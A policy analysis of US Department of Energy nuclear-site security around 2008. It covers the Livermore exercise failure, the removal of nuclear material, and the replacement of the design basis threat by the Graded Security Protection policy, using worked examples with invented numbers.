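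The laboratory had reported completing all the required tests on the gun, but those tests measured how quickly guards could reach and position it, not whether it would work in an attack. Safety and security concerns kept guards from testing it at the Superblock, and environmental concerns kept them from training with it at the nearby range. POGO had objected to the gun from the start because two elementary schools, a middle school and a senior centre were within its one-mile range.

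It isn't clear whether the mock attackers won. Some sources told Lobsenz that the attackers had gained control of the simulated nuclear material, while others familiar with the exercise denied this. The Washington Times (2008) quoted officials who said that the attackers had started inside the fences, in the Superblock area, with inside information they would be very unlikely to have in a real attack. Limits on where the defenders could fire also helped the attackers. If the attackers did start inside the fences, the exercise skipped the outer layers of defence, where guards get their earliest warning, and the result is weak evidence of whether a real group could have got that far. The gun that wouldn't work and the commanders' inability to control their units were still failures in the defence.

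NNSA sent a team of security experts to review the laboratory's response and raised the problems with the board of Lawrence Livermore National Security, the contractor that had taken over the site in October 2007. It later paid the contractor $1.3 million, or 9 percent, of the incentive fee available for safe and secure operations that year. The laboratory began holding larger and more frequent exercises, which increased guard overtime by 30 percent and left a $5.5 million gap in its fiscal year 2009 budget, which NNSA covered. Guards performed successfully in two full exercises in August 2008 and two more in November.

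Glenn Podonsky (2008), the head of HSS, told a House subcommittee on 25 September that "key equipment malfunctions" and some difficulty in carrying out the response had caused the failure, but that he was confident Livermore was adequately protecting its nuclear material. Representative John Dingell was much harsher at the same hearing. *DOE officials detail security concerns at labs*, in Physics Today, quotes him as saying that the inspectors found the guards' lapses "shocking and so serious" that the committee couldn't discuss them in open session. Podonsky was speaking after the successful August exercises, which may explain part of the difference, but his inspectors had not yet confirmed the improvements and did not plan to return until the following spring.

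People involved also disagreed about whether money was to blame. The laboratory said the largest single cause of its security problems was how it had allocated resources, and its officials said they could not pay for everything within their budget. DOE's inspectors thought the laboratory had enough money and people to meet the requirements. NNSA's headquarters security staff blamed the guards' performance mainly on a lack of training. If the inspectors were right, lowering the DBT would not have solved Livermore's problem, since its guards had just performed badly against the weaker 2003 force.

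Laboratory officials told GAO that DOE's repeated changes to the DBT from 2003 to 2005 had made it difficult to complete vulnerability assessments, and that experienced employees had left after NNSA declared the site non-enduring. To keep enough guards until the material was gone, the laboratory agreed in December 2008 to pay up to $50,000 extra over three years to those who stayed.

### Moving the material instead

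GAO, POGO and NNSA all favoured consolidation as another way to cut the cost. A site with no Category I or II material needs no force to defend it, whereas assuming a smaller attacking force might only let a site manage with fewer guards. POGO estimated that security at Livermore cost about $80 million a year and that removing the material would save roughly half of that. The laboratory put the cost of removal at $41.3 million over five years, so on these figures the savings would cover that cost in about a year.

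NNSA agreed with the principle. In a January 2008 announcement, NNSA (2008) quoted an official as saying, "There is too much nuclear weapons material stored at too many different sites." In February 2008 it finished removing Category I and II material from Sandia, seven months ahead of schedule. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *Most sensitive nuclear material removed from Sandia* (2008) described this as the first phase of a plan to consolidate NNSA's material at five sites by 2012.

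Removing the material from Livermore took longer. The first shipment left in late 2006, when NNSA aimed to remove nearly all of it by 2014. In December 2007 the agency moved the date up to 2012. About a quarter of the material had gone by late March 2008, according to NNSA (2008), so most of it was still there during the April exercise.

POGO wanted the rest out by early 2009 and cited Sandia as proof that NNSA could move quickly. It had reason to doubt NNSA's commitment, because DOE's security advisers had recommended in 2000 that DOE clear Livermore, yet in 2005 DOE doubled the amount of plutonium the laboratory could hold. A laboratory spokesman said that 80 percent of the plutonium was surplus and had sat in boxes, ready to ship, for 12 years.

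GAO reviewed the schedule and agreed with NNSA that speeding it up substantially was not feasible. Workers had to purify and stabilise much of the material before they could pack it, and one package of plutonium oxide took about two months to prepare. The plan called for more than 250 packages of nuclear material. The processing equipment already ran around the clock, and new equipment would take years to start up. The laboratory could not ship the material first and process it later, because other sites had no room for unpackaged material. The plutonium already in boxes might have left sooner, but POGO's date for clearing the whole site was unrealistic.

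The receiving sites also had limits. Savannah River, for example, could accept only material that NNSA's programmes no longer needed. William Tobey, who ran NNSA's nonproliferation work, told Congress in March 2008 that consolidation could not succeed unless the department's programme for disposing of surplus material also succeeded. Congress had just cut the US part of that programme by $215 million.

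NNSA met its target for Livermore, announcing on 21 September 2012, nine days before the end of the fiscal year, that the last of the Category I and II material had left. Jonathan Plaue, the on-site representative of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal safety body, wrote in *LLNL Activity Report for Week Ending September 21, 2012* (2012) that the main motive had been to reduce security costs. Los Alamos Daily Post's *NNSA completes removal of high security special nuclear material from LLNL* reported NNSA's figure for the savings, about $40 million, which matches POGO's estimate of the avoidable yearly cost.

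In an October 2006 law, Congress had set a more ambitious goal, which the Department of Energy later summarised as removing all such material from the national security laboratories by 1 March 2012. Livermore missed that date by more than six months. NNSA had never planned to clear Los Alamos by then, and its earlier plans gave a date of 2022.

### "Rather dated" intelligence

Sites that were going to keep their material got no relief from consolidation and still had to meet the 2005 DBT in 2008. On 12 March 2008, Representative Ellen Tauscher of California opened a hearing on DOE's budget by asking whether NNSA could meet that standard at its sites while also dealing with growing cyber threats. She had asked the same thing a year earlier, according to the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for the Department of Energy National Security Programs* (2009). The budget before her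 subcommittee was still based on the assumption that NNSA could. In its *FY 2009* budget outlook, NNSA requested $737 million for physical security and promised full support for phasing in the 2005 DBT.

Podonsky told the same hearing that DOE was taking "another hard look" at the 2005 DBT, then little more than two years old, because it rested on intelligence that was "rather dated". Lobsenz reported him as saying that the threat had changed since 2005 and that DOE needed to decide whether the large expense of bringing some sites into compliance was necessary. In the quoted remarks, Podonsky did not say whether newer intelligence pointed to a larger or a smaller threat, but his questioning of the expense suggests he did not think the threat had grown.

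## August 2008: how the new policy described the attacker

DOE replaced the 2005 DBT on 12 August 2008, five months after Podonsky told Congress that the intelligence behind it was "rather dated". By POGO's count, the new policy was the fourth security requirement for these sites in six years. DOE used newer intelligence to reset the number of attackers and told sites to prepare for a range of attacks instead of a single worst case.

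### The order and its date

DOE has made public only the order's cover sheet, the Department of Energy's *Graded Security Protection (GSP) Policy* (2008). It carries the number 470.3B and an approval date of 12 August 2008, lists HSS as the office behind the order, and cancels the DBT of 29 November 2005. DOE classified the order as Secret, marked it as containing Restricted Data (the legal category for nuclear weapons information) and barred its release to foreigners. According to the sheet, DOE certified the order on 10 May 2011.

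The policy dates from August 2008, though some later accounts date it to November. The Department of Energy's *Design Basis Threat (DBT) Order* (2016), which replaced the policy, gives its date as 12 August 2008, and POGO was already criticising the policy on 25 August, in *In the Midst of Nuclear Weapons Site Security Test Failures* (2008). GAO's January 2010 report gives November in the background section and August in the findings, without explaining the later date. Two University of Texas researchers, Kirkham and Kuperman (2013), repeated the November date in *Protecting U.S. Nuclear Facilities from Terrorist Attack*.

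### DOE's explanation to Congress

Members of Congress asked about the change at a budget hearing on 13 May 2009, recorded in the House Armed Services Committee's *Budget Request for Department of Energy Atomic Energy Defense Activities* (2010). Tauscher, who chaired the hearing, asked how the policy would affect spending on security. Michael Turner of Ohio, the senior Republican, asked what had prompted the change. Podonsky kept his opening statement to a few sentences because members were about to leave for a vote, and neither Tauscher nor Turner got an answer that afternoon.

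Podonsky answered in writing after Tauscher and James Langevin of Rhode Island submitted the question again. His answer takes up about a page and is the fullest public account of the policy. The two "critical factors" he gave were that the intelligence agencies had reassessed the threat and that DOE needed to base protection on many possible attacks. He then described each fault DOE had found in the DBT and what it had done about it.

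Podonsky ran the office that wrote the policy, so his answer is good evidence of DOE's stated reasons but weaker evidence that the faults were as serious as he described. He gave no figures and did not name the sites or exercises he had in mind.

### How many attackers

Podonsky wrote that a "single data point" had strongly influenced the number of attackers in the DBT. He didn't identify it, but the September 11 attacks are the most likely candidate, since the intelligence agencies had argued over whether to treat the hijackers as one group of 19 or as four smaller groups. He added that the intelligence behind the DBT no longer matched observed terrorist activity, and that the numbers didn't reflect improvements in how the agencies analysed, detected and reported threats.

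DOE therefore reset the numbers using newer intelligence. Podonsky did not say whether they rose or fell, but GAO found that the new force was generally smaller. In August 2008, Lobsenz had reported, citing his sources, that the policy came partly from new analyses of the threat to particular DOE sites.

A planner who based the expected number of attackers only on September 11 would overestimate it in most cases. Other attacks that Kirkham and Kuperman reviewed involved fewer people. Two men in a boat attacked the USS Cole in 2000, four bombers struck London in 2005, and ten gunmen attacked Mumbai in November 2008, three months after DOE approved its order.

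A design basis threat isn't meant to describe most attacks. September 11 showed that a group of 19 could form, train and reach its targets without being stopped, and later attacks by smaller groups don't show that this has become impossible. Newer intelligence would justify assuming fewer attackers only if it showed that large groups had become less likely to form or more likely to be caught.

Podonsky's remark about better detection suggests the second of these possibilities. He also wrote that DOE's review had considered how well its own programmes and the rest of the government's could thwart an attack or give early warning of one. He did not explain how this affected the numbers, but the reasoning may have been that a larger plot is harder to hide. If each member of a plot had a 5 percent chance of revealing it (an invented figure), a group of five would have a 77 percent chance of reaching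 the site undetected (0.95 to the fifth power), and a group of 20 a 36 percent chance. If agencies got better at detection, both chances would fall, and the larger group's would fall by a greater proportion.

This is a reasonable argument for expecting fewer large attacks, but a weaker one for leaving them out of a site's plans. In the example, more than a third of the large groups still reach the site, and the guards matter only when everyone else has failed to stop the plot.

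A site that relies on outside help needs that help to be dependable. Congress had NNSA ask the National Research Council, which advised the government on scientific questions, to review its approach to security. The public version of the Council's report, *Understanding and Managing Risk in Security Systems* (2011), concluded that NNSA and the outside organisations responsible for part of the complex's security did not appear to be well coordinated. It did not say whether this applied to intelligence warnings as well as to help during an attack.

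### What the attackers carry

According to Podonsky, sites had taken the Adversary Capabilities List to mean that attackers would use "all" of the listed capabilities in one attack. He said such an attack went beyond any terrorist threat that DOE knew of or anticipated.

To fix this, DOE sorted the capabilities into two bins, "representative" and "sensitive", so that each attack would contain a reasonable combination. Podonsky did not define either word, but he wrote that sites would measure their effectiveness against "credible representative scenarios", which suggests that the representative bin determined whether a site met the standard. The sensitive bin may have been for what analysts call sensitivity testing, here checking how much a site's results would change against better-equipped attackers, but this is only a guess from the name.

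An example with invented numbers shows why DOE might object to combining every capability on the list. Suppose four of the capabilities are uncommon, and each would appear in one attack out of five. If they were independent, all four would appear together in only one attack out of 625. A site that prepared for that combination could spend a great deal of money on an attack that would be rare even among terrorist raids on weapons plants, which are already unlikely.

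But real capabilities are not independent. A group with enough money and training to obtain one rare weapon is more likely to obtain another, and a group with a government's help might have most of the list. The chance that an attacker has every capability on the list could therefore be much higher than one in 625. DOE could reasonably assume that attackers would not normally have the full list, but it would still need some evidence about which capabilities tend to occur together.

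The effect on protection also depends on where DOE put the capabilities it removed from the single attack. If DOE spread them across several attacks, a site would still need a defence against each one, but not against all of them at once. If it moved some into a bin that did not count towards the standard, a site might no longer have to pay for a defence against those. Podonsky's description fits either arrangement.

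### Testing against tactics that terrorists use

According to Podonsky, DOE's policy also did not specifically require sites to show that they could handle the tactics, techniques and procedures that intelligence agencies reported terrorists using, so DOE could not be sure that sites considered them. These are the ways terrorists scout a target, get in and fight. A site might prepare for the right number of attackers with the right weapons but assume that they would fight in a way no terrorist group did.

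The new policy turned the reported methods into "tasks". Each site still wrote its own attack scenarios, but now had to use them to show that its defences worked against the listed methods. For example, if the agencies reported that terrorists were attacking in several small teams at once, a site might have to test its guards against that kind of attack.

According to Kirkham and Kuperman, four gunmen broke into South Africa's Pelindaba nuclear research centre in November 2007 while four other men tried and failed to break in from the opposite side. The four who got in spent 45 minutes inside and reached the emergency control centre in the middle of the facility, then fled when someone triggered an alarm. The gunmen had disabled several layers of security so easily that Kirkham and Kuperman thought they probably had inside information. Podonsky did not mention Pelindaba, but the attack shows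 why inside help and multiple points of entry could matter as well as the number of attackers.

This was an added duty for the sites, whereas the bins probably made their work easier. It would also stay current longer than a fixed description of the attacker if DOE could update the tasks without rewriting the whole order. That rewrite had taken DOE almost two years after September 2001. Podonsky did not say how DOE would update the tasks.

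### Guards "leaning in one direction"

Podonsky's most persuasive criticism was that sites had designed their defences around a single worst-case attack. He wrote that this left them "significantly over-designed". Yet force-on-force exercises had also shown that the guards were "looking/leaning in one direction", a potentially serious weakness.

A defence can be excessive and weak at the same time if a site has more than it needs against the attack in its plan and too little against others. An example with invented numbers shows how.

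Suppose a site has two approaches, and its worst-case attack comes by the main one. If the site masses its guards there, they stop 90 percent of attacks on that approach but only 50 percent on the other. If it then spreads them out, they stop 80 percent of attacks on either approach.

| Position of the guards | Attacks stopped on the main approach | Attacks stopped on the other approach | Attackers' chance of success if they choose the weaker side | Attackers' chance of success if they choose at random |
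|---|---|---|---|---|
| Massed on the main approach | 90% | 50% | 50% | 30% |
| Spread out | 80% | 80% | 20% | 20% |

An attacker who finds the weaker side succeeds 50 percent of the time against the massed guards and 20 percent of the time against the spread-out ones. Without hiring anyone, the site lowers its chance of stopping an attack by 10 percentage points on the strong side and raises it by 30 on the weak side, because the last few guards on a well-defended approach add less than they would on a thinly defended one. Even if spreading the guards out stopped only 70 percent of attacks on each side, the attacker's best chance would fall from 50 percent to 30.

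If an assessment covers only an attack on the main approach, however, spreading out the guards lowers the site's score from 90 percent to 80. A manager then has a reason to keep the guards massed, even though spreading them out is safer. If the assessment tested both approaches and used the lower result, the same change would raise the score from 50 percent to 80, and the manager would have a reason to make it.

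With these numbers, massing the guards is the better choice only if more than three in four attacks would use the main approach, and no site is likely to have good grounds for believing that. The National Research Council advised DOE against using probabilistic risk assessment to design its security, mainly because nobody had a comprehensive analytical basis for defining the strategies attackers might use or their chances of success.

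Attackers can also misjudge a target. According to Kirkham and Kuperman, al-Qaeda considered crashing an aircraft into a nuclear reactor as part of the September 11 plot but rejected the idea because it wrongly believed that the airspace was restricted and the plane would be shot down. An attacker who doesn't know which approach is weaker may choose the stronger one. But a site can't count on such mistakes, especially if the attackers have help from an employee. The National Research Council recommended that sites keep track of what an adversary could find out about them.

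### A range of attacks

DOE's remedy was to make sites write and analyse a range of scenarios. Podonsky said these had to vary the attackers' methods, knowledge of the site, route and objective, as well as the role of any insider. Sites also had to evaluate the separate parts of their defences, account properly for the contribution of security technology, and support a guard force that could move and adapt during a fight. Mobile guards reduce the problem in the example because some of them can respond to either approach.

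Changing any one of these can change the outcome. An insider might only tell the attackers where the alarms are, or might switch them off. The attackers' objective determines whether containing them would be enough. Officials complained that the mock attackers in the April 2008 exercise at Livermore had started inside the fences with unrealistic inside knowledge. Under the new policy, a site would have to consider attackers with different amounts of knowledge and help, but could still argue that a particular combination was not credible.

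Three routes, three kinds of insider role (none, passive and active), three objectives and two levels of knowledge make 54 scenarios, before anyone varies the attackers' weapons or tactics. No site could stage 54 full mock attacks, so somebody has to decide which scenarios to analyse and which of those to test with guards. DOE issued a technical standard for this kind of work, *Vulnerability Assessment*, in March 2010, but it restricts the document to official use, so outsiders can't use it to learn how analysts choose among scenarios or combine the results.

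In 2011, the National Research Council was still asking for a broader set of attack scenarios, covering a plausible range of capabilities, strategies and tactics. Its reviewers named the scenarios that sites used to design, update and test their defences as one of three key shortcomings in NNSA's security. They told sites to add creative methods of inventing scenarios to their usual assessments. They also found that DOE had historically emphasised some security measures at the expense of others.

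That supports Podonsky's diagnosis, because independent reviewers who saw classified material also found fault with the scenarios. It also suggests that the new order had not fixed the problem after more than two years. The reviewers described the GSP policy as an attempt to deal with some of these concerns. But sites were still working out how to apply it, so the reviewers' criticism may have had more to do with slow implementation than with the policy itself.

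### Why a range does not require a smaller attacker

Podonsky cited the reassessed intelligence and the range of scenarios together as reasons for replacing the DBT. Only the intelligence could justify assuming a smaller force, because DOE could have kept the 2005 number of attackers and still told sites to vary the route, the insider and the objective.

In the guard example, spreading out the guards also helps against a stronger attacker, for the same reason. Suppose that against a larger force the massed guards stop 70 percent of attacks on the main approach and 30 percent on the other, while the spread-out guards stop 55 percent on each. Spreading out the guards lowers the attackers' best chance of success from 70 percent to 45 percent, though the site still does worse than it did against the smaller force.

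A site that must defeat every attack on a list does only as well as its worst result, so adding scenarios can make the standard harder to meet but never easier. The standard becomes easier when DOE removes the most difficult attack or weakens the attackers. By Podonsky's account, DOE removed an attack when it stopped sites from combining every listed capability, and by GAO's account it also generally reduced the attacking force. Sites might have found the new standard easier or harder overall, depending on whether these reductions outweighed the extra scenarios and tasks.

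Podonsky's phrase "over-designed" blurs this distinction. The exercises he cited showed that guards were badly placed for an unexpected attack, not that the site had too many guards or that its plan assumed too many attackers. A site with that weakness might move some guards, train them to respond in any direction, or hire more. It would have no reason to cut the force until it had tested the new arrangement.

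The two changes might be connected through cost. A site that has to cover more routes with a fixed number of guards may be able to meet the same standard only against fewer attackers. Podonsky did not make that argument, and it would justify assuming fewer attackers by what DOE could afford, not by what terrorists could do.

### Who checks the scenarios

Podonsky wrote that sites had interpreted and applied the DBT inconsistently, so that sites holding similar material protected it to different standards. DOE had the same problem in 2001, when sites differed in how they interpreted Abraham's order to plan for denial. A policy under which each site invents a range of attacks could make the problem worse, because a site could choose scenarios that suited its existing defences.

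DOE responded with a process run by Scenario Development Review Teams, which were meant to ensure that sites applied the order, the Adversary Capabilities List and DOE's threat guidance in the same way. The teams included vulnerability analysts from across the weapons complex, other specialists, and security staff from HSS and the federal site offices. Analysts from other sites due for review observed and took part, so a Pantex analyst might help review Y-12's scenarios before Pantex's own review. The process also produced a "scoping agreement" for each site, which presumably set out the attacks its assessment would cover.

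This gave the teams considerable influence over the attacker a site had to prepare for. The order set the number of attackers and sorted their capabilities, but a site's guards prepared for specific attackers with a specific route and aim. A team could therefore weaken the standard by accepting easy scenarios, or strengthen it by insisting on harder ones, without changing the order.

The programme office responsible for a site oversaw its review and paid for its protection, so it had a financial interest in the outcome. The team included HSS staff and analysts from other sites, which was some safeguard because they had less reason to favour an easy test. HSS inspectors could also criticise the result later, but Podonsky described their authority as advisory in another answer in the House Armed Services Committee record. The managers responsible for the sites decided whether to accept the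 inspectors' findings and how much risk to take.

POGO probably had these teams in mind in August 2008 when it reported that a "committee of experts" would analyse the security each site needed. Its sources had also said that requirements would vary by site and that some would fall. Brian asked why requirements should differ if all the sites were guarding plutonium and highly enriched uranium.

Podonsky said that the teams would bring more consistency, while Brian expected less consistency. They may have meant different kinds of variation. DOE objected to sites interpreting the same rule differently, but it was willing to set different rules according to the form of the material and what attackers could do with it. Protection might then vary less among sites with similar holdings but more between sites with different holdings. Scenarios would also vary with terrain, even under identical rules.

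### A new name

DOE also changed the title. Podonsky said that "design basis threat" sounded like an assessment of the threat, when the document was really a policy for planning security. The new title, "Graded Security Protection," was meant to make that purpose clearer.

He had a point about the confusion, since a reader who took the title literally might think that DOE was describing the terrorists it expected. In practice, Kirkham and Kuperman write, the DBT is typically below the credible worst case, and the country's other defences would presumably have to cover the gap. Much of the argument over the 2003 DBT was about whether DOE should be allowed any such gap.

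The word "threat" in the old title was useful, though, because it encouraged people to compare the document with the intelligence agencies' estimate and ask why the two differed. The new title made that question less obvious. Peter Stockton, an investigator at POGO, told DOE to "stop playing games with words" and move material out of the sites it couldn't protect. DOE went back to the old title in November 2016.

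GAO called the GSP policy "conceptually identical" to the earlier DBTs, and in a footnote described the 2008 change simply as DOE renaming the DBT. That judgement is compatible with Podonsky's list, which described changes to the attackers and to the way sites tested themselves against them. DOE still specified an attacking force, kept a separate list of its capabilities, and required sites to show through assessments and exercises that they could defeat it.

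It also means that DOE did not need a new type of policy to fix most of the faults he described. Sites had misread the capabilities list, planned for too few kinds of attack and applied the rules unevenly. HSS could have corrected all of this by revising the DBT or issuing clearer guidance under it. In substance, it largely did that, while also changing the number of attackers.

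## How protection was tied to material and consequence

DOE's 2008 policy changed both the adversary guards had to fight and what they had to achieve. Podonsky told the House Armed Services Committee in writing that the old DBT had required a denial strategy for every Category I quantity. He explained that the DBT did not account for recent technical studies of nuclear material. The new policy did, so DOE could grade its strategies, presumably by keeping denial for the most dangerous material and accepting a less demanding strategy for the rest.

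Requiring guards to contain attackers rather than deny them access can save money even if the number of attackers stays the same. To deny access, guards have to stop the attackers before they reach the vault. If containment is enough, guards can also stop them inside or on their way out, so the site may need fewer guards close to the vault.

### Did the old policy require denial for everything?

In January 2010, GAO described a less uniform rule under the 2003 DBT. It wrote that sites had to deny attackers "hands-on" access to nuclear weapons, test devices, and all Category I material in transit. For other Category I material at a fixed site, guards had to stop attackers before they could complete their task. GAO had described the same DBT differently in April 2004.

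| Material | GAO in 2004, on the 2003 DBT | GAO in 2010, on the 2003 DBT | Podonsky, on "the DBT" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and test devices at a site | Stop attackers before they complete a theft | Keep attackers from getting their hands on them | Denial |
| Category I material in transit | Not described | Keep attackers from getting their hands on it | Denial |
| Other Category I material at a site | Stop attackers from leaving with it; deny them access or time if they could make an improvised nuclear device | Stop attackers before they complete their task | Denial |

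Part of the disagreement is over what "denial" means. In 2010 GAO used the word both for keeping attackers away from the material and for interrupting them in time. If Podonsky used it as broadly, the two accounts nearly agree, except that he wrote of "all" Category I quantities and GAO wrote of "most" sites.

GAO and Podonsky differ on whether DOE already graded its protection strategies before 2008. According to GAO it did, because a warhead and a store of plutonium at a fixed site came under different rules in 2003. Podonsky presented graded strategies as a result of the technical studies. But in the same answer he wrote that the new policy "maintains" a graded programme based on the material's attractiveness and the consequences of losing it, which suggests that at least some of the grading predated 2008.

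Podonsky and GAO may also have been describing different versions of the DBT. Podonsky was explaining why DOE had replaced the 2005 version. GAO was describing the 2003 version because DOE had told sites to keep meeting it while they studied the new policy. DOE had also issued a DBT in October 2004, which GAO said required "enhanced protection strategies". If those strategies meant denial for all Category I material, and if DOE kept that requirement when it cut the number of attackers in 2005, Podonsky and GAO could each be right about the version they described.

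Abraham's directive of October 2001 is the clearest public example of a denial requirement that applied to everyone. According to GAO, DOE replaced it in the 2003 DBT with separate definitions of denial of access and denial of task. DOE therefore seems to have graded its strategies in 2003, moved towards denial in more places in 2004, and loosened the rule again in 2008. This sequence fits both Podonsky's and GAO's accounts, but it depends on a guess about what the 2005 DBT contained.

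### What attackers could do with the material

Four outcomes matter for grading: theft of a weapon, theft of material, a nuclear explosion at the site (from a finished weapon or an improvised device), and a release of radioactive material. Containment can prevent the two kinds of theft, but not an explosion or a release.

The possibility of an improvised device could change a site's whole strategy. Brian said in *Testimony of Danielle Brian, POGO's Executive Director* that most sites with this vulnerability had planned to contain attackers inside the facility. DOE then told these sites to deny attackers access, because they could make a device in minutes with certain kinds of material.

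DOE first had to decide at which sites attackers could make a device from the material stored there. Under the 2003 DBT, it set up a team of weapons designers and security specialists to examine each site. The team briefed senior officials in March 2004, and the Deputy Secretary sent guidance to the sites in early April. Until then, some Environmental Management sites had no information about whether their material could be used this way, because DOE shared this knowledge with so few people. Even after the guidance arrived, security officials responsible for DOE's non-NNSA sites told GAO that there was confusion about whether and how it applied to their sites.

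A finding by the team about what attackers could do with a certain material can move a site from containment to denial, and a later finding could move it back. In 2004 the team's findings threatened to raise costs at some sites. Podonsky described later studies as a reason to stop requiring denial everywhere.

Radioactive release is harder to grade because the result depends on which harm DOE counts. In 1998 its security office said that terrorists would not find sabotage intended to cause a release attractive as long as a site met the basic security requirements. The 2003 DBT covered such sabotage, but its measure of severity was limited to the immediate radiation dose, which GAO criticized. A DOE analysis cited by GAO in 2004 found that a plutonium release at one NNSA site could contaminate several hundred square miles and eventually cause thousands of cancer deaths. Podonsky did not say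 whether the 2008 policy still judged severity by immediate dose.

### How a lower consequence lowers the standard

The formula for conditional risk, R = C × (1 − PE), shows what grading by consequence means for a site's defences. If DOE fixes the risk it will tolerate, the effectiveness a site needs is:

PE = 1 − R/C

DOE classifies the values that separate low, moderate and high risk, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose DOE tolerates a conditional risk of 0.1 at every site. A site holding an asset whose loss would have a consequence of 1 needs an effectiveness of 0.9, and a site holding an asset with a consequence of 0.5 needs 0.8.

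| Consequence (C) | Effectiveness the site needs | Chance of failure DOE accepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 0.60 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 0 | 100% |

Halving the consequence doubles the chance of failure that DOE accepts, but the second site still needs most of the first site's effectiveness. If both sites detect 95 percent of attacks in time to respond, guards at the first must win about 95 percent of the resulting fights and guards at the second about 84 percent. The lower requirement could still save a lot of money, since the last few percentage points of effectiveness are likely to cost the most.

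When the consequence is no greater than the tolerated risk, as in the bottom row, the formula requires no protection at all. DOE therefore couldn't rely on the formula alone and would also need minimum rules for each category of material, however low the calculated risk.

The result is also sensitive to errors in the consequence score. If DOE scores an asset at 0.5 when the score should be 1, a site with an effectiveness of 0.8 has a risk of 0.2, twice what DOE meant to tolerate. Radioactive release could produce a larger error. Suppose immediate doses alone give a score of 0.1, but counting later cancers and contaminated land raises it to 0.4. The required effectiveness then rises from zero to 0.75, even though the material and the attackers are the same.

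For a site with less dangerous material, DOE can also assume fewer attackers, allow a less demanding strategy, and accept a lower chance of success, all at once. Each step may be reasonable alone, but by combining them DOE can count the lower consequence several times. Suppose the second site reaches its required effectiveness of 0.8 against a small force but would reach only 0.6 against the force DOE assumes at the first site. If the larger force attacked, the risk would be 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, which is again twice the tolerated level. DOE would have allowed for the lower consequence twice, in the required effectiveness and in the size of the assumed force.

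This would not be a mistake if terrorists were likely to send fewer people after the less dangerous material, but that claim needs its own evidence. A study showing that the material is hard to use doesn't establish how many people terrorists would send after it.

### Who stayed at the top level

The Project On Government Oversight (POGO) reported in August 2008 that Pantex and the office that transports nuclear weapons would remain at the highest level of protection, which it described as comparable to the 2004 DBT. POGO's *Transforming the U.S. Strategic Posture and Weapons Complex* (2009) says the 2004 DBT assumed close to the 19 attackers of September 11, with far more lethal weapons and much larger truck bombs than DOE had assumed in 2003.

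The information about Pantex and the transport office came from POGO's unnamed sources. It is consistent with GAO's finding that DOE "generally" assumed a smaller force under the new policy. That wording allows for exceptions, though GAO did not name any in its public report. The information also matches what POGO had reported about the 2005 DBT, when DOE exempted the same two operations from its cut.

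Pantex is an obvious choice for the strictest form of denial because it handles finished weapons. The transport office carries weapons too, but it also moves other Category I material, and according to GAO's 2010 account, the 2003 DBT applied that standard to everything it carried. The same plutonium could therefore need stricter protection in a truck than in a vault. This is probably because convoys travel on public highways without the vaults and fences of a fixed site, and attackers who defeated the escort would already be outside any perimeter.

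The level of protection required at the other long-term sites is less clear. POGO said that requirements would fall at some sites and believed that DOE might lower some of them below even the 2003 DBT, but it did not name the sites. Y-12 is the most important of the unclear cases because it is the country's main store of highly enriched uranium and POGO did not list it among the sites that kept the highest requirements.

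### "Guarding the same thing"

Lobsenz also reported Brian's objection that sites should not have different requirements if they are all "guarding the same thing", by which she meant highly enriched uranium and plutonium. A bomb made with uranium from one site would do as much damage as one made with the same amount and form of uranium from another. If DOE sets protection by consequence, it should protect sites with the same material equally or explain any difference.

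Terrorists can also choose their target. If two sites hold the same kind of uranium, a group that knows which is easier to attack will go there. Strong defences at the other site then do little to stop terrorists from getting uranium. DOE keeps its requirements secret partly to make this comparison difficult, but an insider might know enough to make it.

Stockton went further and argued that DOE had ranked the dangers in the wrong order. He told Lobsenz that studies indicated terrorists could detonate a crude device made of highly enriched uranium much more easily than a warhead with sophisticated locks. A warhead's locks still offer some protection after attackers defeat the guards, but loose uranium has no equivalent. If he was right, DOE was assuming its largest attacking force at the place where successful attackers might find it hardest to cause a nuclear explosion, and a smaller force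 at places where it might be easier.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose a warhead would do twice as much harm as a crude uranium device, with consequences of 1 and 0.5. Suppose also that attackers who reach the warhead have a 5 percent chance of setting it off before guards retake the building, while those who reach the uranium have a 25 percent chance of making a device work. The expected harm is 0.05 for the warhead and 0.125 for the uranium, so the uranium is the more dangerous target. If the two chances were swapped, the warhead would be ten times as dangerous as the uranium.

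So when Brooks argued in 2004 that building a device is harder than using a finished weapon, he was disagreeing with Stockton about those two chances. The example leaves out theft, one of DOE's main concerns about finished weapons. A site can also face both dangers, and grading it by the worse one would be safer than by the one DOE thinks more likely.

GAO had supported part of POGO's case four years earlier, when it objected to assuming fewer attackers at sites where intruders could make a nuclear device. It recommended that DOE re-examine its graded approach at those sites, and later listed the recommendation as implemented. DOE raised the assumed threat in October 2004 but, if POGO is right, lowered it again at those sites in 2005.

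At POGO's request, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, calculated the effects of a 10-kiloton explosion at Y-12. It estimated that a daytime explosion would cause more than 60,000 casualties among nearby residents, including almost 5,000 deaths. POGO added the 13,000 people who worked at Y-12 and neighbouring Oak Ridge National Laboratory and put total deaths at about 18,000. A full-yield warhead might kill more people, but it is hard to put 18,000 deaths in a lower class of disaster.

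### When the same material is not the same

DOE's best reply is that "highly enriched uranium and plutonium" is a broad term. Category I includes metal, oxides and some solutions, and attackers could not use all of them equally quickly. If a study showed that attackers could not turn a particular form into a device during an attack, the guards would mainly have to prevent theft and the release of radioactive material. Containment could be enough against theft, but the site would need separate measures against a release.

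Two sites with highly enriched uranium could then reasonably use different strategies. GAO drew a similar distinction in 2010, noting that Hanford had shipped out its "highest value" Category I material but would keep "lower value" Category I material for the foreseeable future. GAO expected Hanford to be able to shrink or downgrade its guard force, even though it would still hold material in DOE's highest category.

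This reply counters Brian's objection only where the forms of the material differ. It would not explain why two sites with the same quantity of metal should have different requirements. Podonsky, who had criticised sites for protecting similar material unequally, seems to have agreed with her on that point, but he thought DOE's studies could show which materials were similar.

Location is a weaker reason for different requirements than it first appears, although POGO thought it mattered a great deal. POGO attributed Savannah River's better security partly to the site's size and remoteness, and it called a mostly underground building at the Nevada Test Site the most secure in the complex. It argued that no amount of money could protect the material at Livermore.

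But these differences affect how hard it is to defeat a given force, and each site's vulnerability assessment already accounts for that. A remote site may need fewer guards than a crowded one to stop the same 15 attackers. DOE would have reason to assume a force of ten instead only if remoteness also made a large attack harder to mount or easier to detect.

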